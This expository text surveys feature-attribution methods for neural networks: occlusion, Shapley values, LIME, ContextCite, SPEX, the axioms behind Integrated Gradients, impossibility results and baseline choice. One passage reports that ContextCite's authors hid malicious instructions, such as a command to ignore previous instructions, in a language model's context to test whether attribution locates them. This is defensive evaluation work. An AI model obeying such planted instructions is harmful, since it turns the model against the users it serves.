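According to *Playing the Network Backward*, several groups used attribution patching in 2024 to locate the components responsible for particular behaviours. In 2025 researchers used attributions in language models to distinguish attention heads that draw on the prompt from heads that draw on knowledge stored in the weights. In 2026 researchers used them to steer a model's output towards its instructions or the evidence it is given.

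Saturation causes the same errors for activations as for pixels. Suppose the output depends on an activation a through f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), and a is 2 in the first run and 0 in the second. Attribution patching predicts no change, because the slope at 2 is 0, but copying the activation from the second run into the first lowers the output by 1. In the opposite direction, the slope at 0 is 1, so the method predicts a rise of 2, twice the true effect. Averaging the slope between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does, gives the correct change in both directions, but each additional point in the average requires another backward pass.

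## How occlusion and other removal methods compute their scores

Removal methods change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output directly, instead of extrapolating it from gradients. Activation patching does the same with a network's inner activations. Removal methods only need to run the model, so they work even when its weights are secret, but they usually need many runs.

### A grey square on a photograph

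Applying occlusion to a 224-by-224-pixel photograph requires choosing the size of the square and its stride, which is how far it moves between runs. With a 32-by-32-pixel square and a stride of 16 pixels, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and record the output for the chosen class.
2. Cover the top left corner with the grey square, run the network again and subtract the new output from the original one. The difference is the score for this position.
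3. Move the square 16 pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, return to the left edge and move down 16 pixels.

The square fits into (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions per row, and there are 13 rows, so the map takes 169 runs plus the one on the intact photograph. A stride of 1 gives a finer map but takes 193 × 193 = 37,249 runs plus one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the score as

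R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i))

where m_i is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

When the squares overlap, their scores also have to be combined. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds the relative drop in probability to every pixel under the square. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, each pixel gets 0.75. With the squares above, most pixels lie under four squares but a corner pixel lies under only one, so a plain sum makes the edges of the map look less important than they are. Averaging each pixel's scores instead avoids this.

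The size of the square affects the map even more. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and recommends 35, judging by eye that it best balances sharpness and smoothness. Ancona and colleagues found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Small and large squares remove different things, so a large-square map is not just a blurred version of a small-square map. The fill can also vary, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

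### Erasing words

A text already comes in pieces, so there is no square to choose. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured how much worse a network then judged the sentiment. A sentence of 20 words takes 21 runs. Let L be −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. This loss is 0 when the network is certain of the correct label and grows as P falls. The score of a word w is

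I(w) = (L without w − L) / L

The formula in their paper has the opposite sign, but the scores in their tables follow this one. If erasing a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.6, L rises from 0.105 to 0.511 and the word scores 3.8. For the most accurate of their three networks, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. Such large scores result partly from dividing by L. A fall in P from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, more than the much larger fall from 0.9 to 0.6, because L starts at only 0.01.

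A negative score means the network does better without the word. In the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it removed 90% of the loss. Li and colleagues used such words to find what confuses the network, such as praise in a sentence critical overall. They also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision.

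Biologists use a method similar to occlusion on DNA. Shrikumar and colleagues describe "in-silico mutagenesis", which changes one position of a genetic sequence at a time and records the effect on the network's output.

### Three choices behind every removal method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it measures, and how it summarises the results.

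A method can set parts of the input to zero or grey, blur them, or replace them with values from other examples. One early method instead trained a separate model for every set of parts, which requires no replacement values but takes far more computation.

The output is usually the probability or logit of one class, but some methods measure the error against the true label, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog because the wolf wears a collar. Covering the collar lowers the output for "dog", so the collar gets a positive score if the method measures that output. If the method measures error instead, the collar gets a negative score because covering it reduces the error.

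The summary is computed from values of u(S), the output when only the parts in the set S remain. An input with d parts has 2^d such sets, which is over a million for 20 parts. Occlusion uses only the full set and the d sets that lack one part, while other methods use more.

| Method | How it removes parts | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros or grey | Prediction | Drop in output when one part is missing |
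| CXPlain | Zeros | Error against the true label | Rise in error when one part is missing |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output over random sets that contain the part |
| LIME (for images) | A default such as grey | Prediction | The part's coefficient in a fitted sum |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | A small set whose removal lowers the output |
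| Extremal Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | A set of fixed size that keeps the output high |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues tested more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

### When either of two inputs is enough

The summaries differ most when two inputs can replace each other. The capped sum from earlier shows this in its simplest form:

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0

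The output is 0 if both inputs are absent and 1 if at least one is present:

u(∅) = 0, u({a}) = 1, u({b}) = 1, u({a, b}) = 1

Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, although removing both lowers the output by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use such a network to show that occlusion can underestimate inputs. Each 0 correctly measures the effect of removing one input alone, but it would be wrong to add the scores and conclude that the inputs don't matter.

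Li and colleagues found redundancy in real networks. They set the 50 numbers in each word vector to zero one at a time, and the 31st dominated almost all their tasks. When they deleted this number and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant. Networks retrained without either number performed as well as before. So a large removal effect shows that a trained network relies on a feature, but the same information may also be available elsewhere in the input.

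**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a group among its members. Add the inputs one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output rises with each. The Shapley value of an input is its average rise over all possible orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, b gets the 1 and a gets nothing. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of ½. For d inputs, the formula is

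φ_i = (1/d) · Σ_S [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i, |S| is the size of S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The values always add up to u of the full set minus u of the empty set, which is completeness again. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method that scores features this way. Computing the values exactly takes all 2^d sets, so in practice one estimates them from a sample.

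Integrated Gradients also gives ½ and ½, as calculated earlier, but the two methods do not always agree. For a²·b at (1, 1), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, but Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b.

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, but it can give the same scores to functions that depend on their inputs differently. At (1, 1), each input gets ½ both for the product a·b, where both inputs are necessary, and for the capped sum, where either is enough.

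**LIME** fits a simple model to the outputs for many random sets:

u(S) ≈ b₀ + Σ_i b_i·z_i, where z_i is 1 if S contains part i and 0 otherwise

The coefficients b_i are the scores. With equal weight on all four sets, the best fit to the capped sum has b₀ = ¼ and coefficients of ½ and ½. It predicts ¼, ¾, ¾ and 1¼ where the true outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, because a plain sum cannot level off. Users can weight the sets differently, and Covert and colleagues show how the choice affects the scores. If only the full set and the sets missing one part get any weight, the coefficients are the occlusion scores. One weighting that favours very small and very large sets gives the Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates by this regression.

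**RISE** keeps each part with probability ½ and scores a part by the average output over the sets that contain it. In the capped sum, a and b both score 1, but even a third input with no effect on the output would score ¾, the average output over the four combinations of a and b. A RISE score therefore means little without comparing it to the scores of other parts.

**Learned masks** select a set of parts instead of scoring them one by one. Meaningful Perturbations looks for the set whose removal gives the lowest value of

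output after removal + λ · number of parts removed

For the capped sum, this comes to 1 if nothing is removed, 1 + λ if one input is removed and 2λ if both are. With λ below ½, the mask selects both inputs, which occlusion misses. Extremal Perturbations fixes the size of the set and looks for the set of that size that keeps the output highest. If the size is one, it selects either a or b, and the result doesn't show that the other would have done as well. Covert and colleagues warn that selection methods can mislead users in this way. Since trying every set would take too long, both methods let the mask take values between 0 and 1, so that an optimiser can adjust it gradually.

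### How gradients approximate occlusion

Ancona and colleagues write the occlusion score of a single input x_i, with a zero baseline, in terms of slopes:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) = x_i · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x with αx_i in place of x_i) dα

The occlusion score is thus the input times its average slope on the way from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input replaces this average with the slope at the end. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. For a smooth function, the next term gives the main error:

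occlusion score = x_i·f′ − ½·x_i²·f″ + …

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to x_i at the actual input. The approximation is good if x_i is close to zero or if the slope hardly changes along the way, and exact if f is linear in x_i. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, gradient times input gives 3 × 6 = 18, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 9. Saturation causes an error in the other direction. For min(1, x) at x = 2, gradient times input gives 0 and occlusion gives 1.

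In the capped sum with two inputs, the slope for a is zero all the way from 1 down to 0 as long as b stays at 1, so the approximation is exact and both occlusion and gradient times input give 0. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that either measures an input's role correctly. Integrated Gradients gives a different result because it moves all the inputs together, so it also passes through points where b is small and a affects the output.

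Adding up gradient times input over a patch's pixels approximates the effect of removing the whole patch, but it leaves out interactions between the pixels. For the function a·b at (1, 1), the scores add up to 2, while setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output by 1.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the network. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods. They also removed pixels from an image of a zero, starting with the highest scores, using the rankings from occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion's ranking had the larger effect for about the first 20 pixels, after which Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. This fits the formulas, since occlusion measures each pixel on its own, but the result comes from a single image.

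### Removing sentences from a language model's context

Language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses removal to find which sentences in those documents led the model to make a given statement. Those sentences don't necessarily support the statement, because the model may have misread them. The method has four steps.

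1. Pick a random subset of the sentences and delete the rest from the context.
2. Compute the probability that the model assigns to its original statement, given the shortened context. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Convert this probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and is therefore easier to fit with a sum.
4. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets, then fit a sum with one coefficient per sentence, as in LIME. The coefficients are the scores.

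In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context has 98 sentences and the method uses only 32 subsets. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so they use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. They checked this assumption on news summaries and question answering, and found that few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed.

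The ContextCite paper compared its method with removing one sentence at a time, attention weights, the size of the gradient and the similarity between sentence and statement, using two language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 random subsets of sentences, ContextCite matched or outperformed all the alternatives. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Removing one sentence at a time is by definition the best way to find the single sentence with the largest effect, so ContextCite's advantage must lie in predicting what happens when several sentences are removed. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one alone changes little, but some random subsets lack both.

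Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions. When such an attack changed the model's answer, the hidden instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time. Because the researchers knew the cause in advance, this is a stronger test than the comparison, which also measured success by removing sentences.

### Interactions among many words

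ContextCite assigns each sentence a single coefficient, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a word-level example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together.

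SPEX therefore gives a coefficient F(T) to every set of words T, including single words:

u(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

The sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of words from T remain in the text. For the capped sum, F({a}), F({b}) and F({a, b}) are all −¼. For the product, F({a}) and F({b}) are also −¼, but F({a, b}) is +¼. The pair's coefficient thus distinguishes the case where either input is enough from the case where both are necessary, which the Shapley values could not do.

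A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and over 166 million triples, and methods that go through all the combinations stop being practical at about 20 inputs. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks that divide the coefficients into groups, then computes each group's sum from the model's outputs. If a group contains just one large coefficient, the sum is close to that coefficient. To find out which set of words the coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the measurements with certain words switched from present to absent or back. The sum changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set, and an error-correcting code like those used in telecommunications corrects mistakes caused by noise.

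This still takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number roughly tenfold by exploiting a regularity in the coefficients. When a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets that lack one of these words usually have large coefficients too. In the paper's examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, this held for over 80% of such smaller sets. Decision trees are good at finding this pattern because they are built by picking one word at a time and then others that matter in combination with it. ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to reproduce what the trees have learned. The method should work less well when the output depends on whether exactly one of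 two words is present, since neither word then has an average effect of its own for a tree to detect.

Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new random masks about 15% to 25% better than LASSO with one coefficient per input. SPEX often did worse than LASSO at these numbers of runs. ProxySPEX reduced the time needed by a smaller factor than the number of runs, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a larger model of images and captions. The comparison used up to 16,384 runs for a review of 256 words, so explaining a single prediction in terms of interactions still takes a lot of computation.

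## What proofs establish about attribution methods

Attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction, and you can't tell from a heatmap which scores are wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to identify the wrong scores, but no test they could think of could separate the effects of unnatural altered inputs, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, properties that an acceptable method should have.

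### Six axioms

Let φ_i(f) be the score of feature i when a method explains the output of model f at input x with baseline x′.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | x_j = x′_j for all j ≠ i and f(x) ≠ f(x′) ⇒ φ_i(f) ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | f does not vary with x_i ⇒ φ_i(f) = 0 |
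| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | f(z) = g(z) for all z ⇒ φ(f) = φ(g) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Σ_i φ_i(f) = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | φ(αf + βg) = αφ(f) + βφ(g) |
| Symmetry | Two features that play the same role and have the same values get the same score | swapping i and j never changes f, x_i = x_j and x′_i = x′_j ⇒ φ_i(f) = φ_j(f) |

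The sensitivity axiom concerns the change in output between the baseline and the input, not the slope at the input. The raw gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) violates the axiom at x = 2, where the function is saturated and the gradient is zero, even though the output differs from its value at the baseline x = 0.

Guided backpropagation violates all six. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units always outputs 0. At x = 1, the backward signals reaching the two units are 1 and −1. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives x a score of 1, although x has no effect on the output.

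DeepLIFT has a similar problem. At the point (3, 1), its Rescale rule gave the two inputs scores of (1.5, −0.5) in one network and (2, −1) in another that computes the same function. Subtracting the second network from the first produces a network that always outputs 0, but DeepLIFT gives its inputs scores of −0.5 and 0.5. These scores satisfy completeness because they add up to 0, but they are wrong because neither input affects the output.

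| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule, no multiplied activations) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion of single features | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
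| Shapley values (fixed baseline) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all six axioms, yet they give different scores for a²·b. A theorem that uniquely identifies one of them must therefore assume more than these axioms.

### What the theorem for Shapley values assumes

Shapley's 1953 theorem concerns u(S), the output when only the features in the set S are present. As Sarpong and Commey state the theorem, if u(∅) = 0, exactly one way of scoring the features satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity, with each axiom restated for u.

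The proof starts with functions u_T, where T is a set of features and u_T(S) is 1 if S contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are dummies and score 0. Those in T are interchangeable and their scores add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every u is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity determines all the other scores. For example, the capped sum is u_{a} + u_{b} − u_{a,b}, so a scores 1 + 0 − ½ = ½.

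In this setting, a feature is either present or absent. Integrated Gradients uses outputs at points in between, so the theorem implies nothing about how it compares with Shapley values.

The theorem also takes u as given, and u depends on how one removes a feature. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data and average zero. At (1, 1), replacing absent features with zero gives scores of 1 and 0. Inferring the absent feature from the present one instead gives each feature a score of ½, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Both results satisfy Shapley's axioms for the u they use, although the second gives credit to a feature the model ignores. A 2017 theorem by Lundberg and Lee derives Shapley values from different axioms, but it also does not specify which u to use.

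### The corrected theorems for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues based their argument for Integrated Gradients on two false claims. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

The first relied on a theorem about dividing a project's cost among its participants, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks, so paths that double back are also allowed. Take x₁·x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Along one such path, x₂ rises to 1, then x₁ rises to 1, and finally x₂ falls back to 0. This path gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, whereas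 a path that never reverses keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both variables a score of 0.

The same detour shows that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity, contrary to a remark in the 2017 paper. For x₁·(1 − x₂), only x₁ differs between baseline and input, and the output rises from 0 to 1, but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.

Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Shapley values are one such average, taken over the n! paths that move n features one at a time.

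The second step failed because the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas noted in 2021 that a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores the same:

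φ(x, x′, f) = φ(T(x), T(x′), f∘T⁻¹)

where T multiplies one feature by a nonzero constant and adds another constant. One can then rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. All features now have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it remains straight in the original units. This proves that Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that use a single path without reversals. Shapley values average over many paths, so the theorem excludes them by assumption.

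Another of their theorems covers a much wider class of methods but needs a stronger axiom, proportionality. This axiom requires each score to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives ¾ and ¼, as proportionality requires, while the Shapley values are both ½. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It suits investors who all contribute dollars, but it is hard to see why it should hold for words in a sentence.

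A uniquely determined method can also give unstable scores. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁ at (1.01, 1) and to x₂ at (1, 1.01). At (1, 1) the method is undefined, because the straight path from the baseline runs along x₁ = x₂, where max has no gradient.

### A question that complete scores cannot answer

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher credit score would raise the output of a lender's model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that judging this from the sign of the credit score's attribution can be no better than guessing, and that no more sophisticated way of interpreting the attributions helps.

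The theorem concerns how the output changes when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value x_j. Someone must decide which of two patterns the output follows, such as "rises" or "falls", using only the attribution at x.

- The method is complete. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution.
- The method is linear in a weaker sense than in the table of axioms. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must be the same as if its own function were the whole model.
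- The baseline has some probability of giving feature j a value more than δ away from x_j, but within the feature's possible range.
- The class of possible models includes those that follow either pattern near x_j and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy this condition for patterns that are themselves made of straight pieces.

Let r₁ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that follow the first pattern, and r₂ the same for the second. Then r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1, and flipping a coin achieves a sum of 1.

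Two models with a single feature show why. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.1.

| | Output from 0 to 0.9 | Output from 0.9 to 1.1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −x/9 | x − 1 (rises) | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | x/9 | 1 − x (falls) | 0 | 0 |

Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for both models, so any rule based on the score must treat them alike. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability p, it is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. If model B's line to the left of 0.9 were changed so that the model output −5 at 0, its score would be 5, although its output would still fall near 1. The weak form of linearity reduces the problem with more features to this one.

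The result covers Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, which fills in absent features independently of those present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the form that takes the present features into account, but did not prove it. The theorem does not apply to the raw gradient, because the raw gradient is not complete. It gives the correct direction for small enough changes whenever the slope is not zero.

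A worst-case guarantee does not show whether ordinary models behave like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. Their proof requires the baseline distribution to have a mean of zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, each equally likely, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ for about 31% of draws of a.

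They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting features with an unusually large effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image features were single pixels, so these results are weak evidence about scores summed over larger regions.

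### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Suppose the output is 0 at the current input and its slope is never steeper than L, and we want to know whether the output reaches ε anywhere as one feature increases by up to δ. They try n random values of the feature in this range and answer yes if any output is above 0.

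If the output never rises above 0, the answer is always correct. If it reaches ε somewhere, it must be above 0 within a distance of ε/L on either side, because it cannot fall faster than L. A random value lands in this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so the chance of detecting the change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. This formula assumes that the peak is not at the edge of the range. If it is, only one side counts, which halves each run's probability, so it takes 11 runs to exceed 90%.

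The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting a change in the model's output. If the change occurs only in one corner of the range, more than 22 million runs are needed. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, however the runs are chosen. Direct queries are therefore a good way to check one feature or a few specific edits, but not to search through every combination of pixels.

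### One function added to every logit

The choice of output can also make an attribution arbitrary. Add the same function g(x) to the logit of every class. The probabilities do not change, since the common factor cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

Adding the same function g to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of the logit for class c from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that logit gradients can be given any structure without changing the classifier's probabilities. For example, take two classes with logits 2x₁ and 0, and add 5x₂ to both. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ now appears to matter most, although neither probability depends on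 it. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear in the function they explain, so their scores for a logit also change by the scores they assign to g.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used logits rather than probabilities because probabilities also reflect evidence against other classes. The argument about g shows the drawback of this choice, which *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates on VGG19, a large image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

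One remedy is to explain the logarithm of the probability:

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k·∇S_k

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to both terms of the gradient, and these cancel because the probabilities sum to one. But this gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of its answer. In the difference between two logits, g also cancels, and the gradient does not vanish merely because the network is almost certain. Attributing this difference explains why the network favours one class over the other.

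Training on class labels does not penalise g, so it is puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became clearer, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. These maps were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network did not need. This suggests that a convincing gradient map may partly reflect the appearance of the images, but the experiment does not measure how much g distorts the maps of ordinary networks.

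### Whether axioms decide which method is right

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, regard the uniqueness of Shapley values as strong theoretical support for their faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey disagree, arguing that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers.

The proofs mostly support Sarpong and Commey. Completeness is a reasonable requirement for dividing up an output, but it is irrelevant to the question of what a small change would do. The raw gradient violates sensitivity and completeness, yet it can be used to answer the applicant's question about small changes, which Integrated Gradients cannot do reliably. Dummy and implementation invariance can expose errors in a method whatever the question about the model's outputs, although satisfying them does not make its scores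 useful. For example, a score of 0.5 for a feature that never affects the output is wrong whether it is read as a slope, a removal effect or a share.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, a ranking cannot be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete enough to order every pair of features. Equally good models can rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to another.

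Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where two methods disagree and both answers are defensible. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley values are ½ and ½. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The Integrated Gradients result suits someone who wants to know which input limits the output, since only x₁ does. The equal split makes more sense for dividing credit between two necessary inputs, because setting either to zero makes the output zero.

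## The baseline problem, and why zero is a troublesome choice

The axioms restrict how a method may divide up the output once someone has chosen a baseline, but they leave the choice open. Most people choose a vector of zeros, which for a photograph usually means a black image. This causes trouble because of the factor x_i − x′_i in Integrated Gradients. If a feature's value equals its baseline value, the score is

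φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average slope = 0 · average slope = 0

however steep the slope. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores exactly zero, as the black ball did with gradient times input. The same happens in DeepLIFT, which multiplies by the same difference, and in occlusion with black squares, since painting a black pixel black does not alter the picture.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect on a photograph of a killer whale. The network classified the picture correctly, but the map did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Those parts would score zero even if the network depended on them heavily, so the map gives no evidence of whether they mattered.

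Sturmfels and colleagues also imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but a zero baseline gives a patient with that level a score of 0 for blood sugar. The baseline is also odd for everyone else, because it compares each patient with somebody dying of low blood sugar rather than somebody whose level is unknown.

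### Two pixels and three baselines

Let a model compute f(a, b) = a − b for a picture with two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the picture (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, the output is 1. The slope is 1 for a and −1 for b everywhere, so with a baseline of (a′, b′) Integrated Gradients gives

φ_a = (1 − a′) · 1 = 1 − a′ and φ_b = (0 − b′) · (−1) = b′

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
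|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three sets of scores satisfy completeness. The usual advice, described in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), is to pick a baseline whose output is near zero so that the scores explain the output itself. All three baselines also meet this condition. Any uniform grey of brightness c has an output of 0 and gives the scores 1 − c and c, so a user can produce any split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by choosing the shade.

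Occlusion gives the same splits. With black as the filler, covering pixel a lowers the output from 1 to 0, and covering pixel b changes nothing. With white, covering b lowers the output to 0, and covering a changes nothing. With mid-grey, covering either pixel lowers the output by 0.5. The methods agree because the model is linear, so their agreement doesn't help us choose the baseline.

### Zero depends on how the picture is stored

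Zero does not always mean black, because many image networks subtract the average colour from every pixel before the first layer. An all-zero input to such a network is a uniform image of that average colour. Two people who both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different baseline images for the same photograph, such as a black one and an average-coloured one.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2017 that attributions should stay the same under certain transformations, such as adding a constant to the input data, as Jain, Salman and colleagues note in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). One can test this with two networks that treat a picture identically but receive it in different numbers. Suppose the first layer of one network computes w·x + b. If the other network receives x + m, where m is the constant, a different bias in its first layer cancels the shift:

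w·(x + m) + (b − m·Σ_i w_i) = w·x + b

After the first layer the networks are identical, so they have the same outputs and gradients. The raw gradient therefore passes the constant-shift test. Gradient times input fails it because the shift changes the input but not the gradient.

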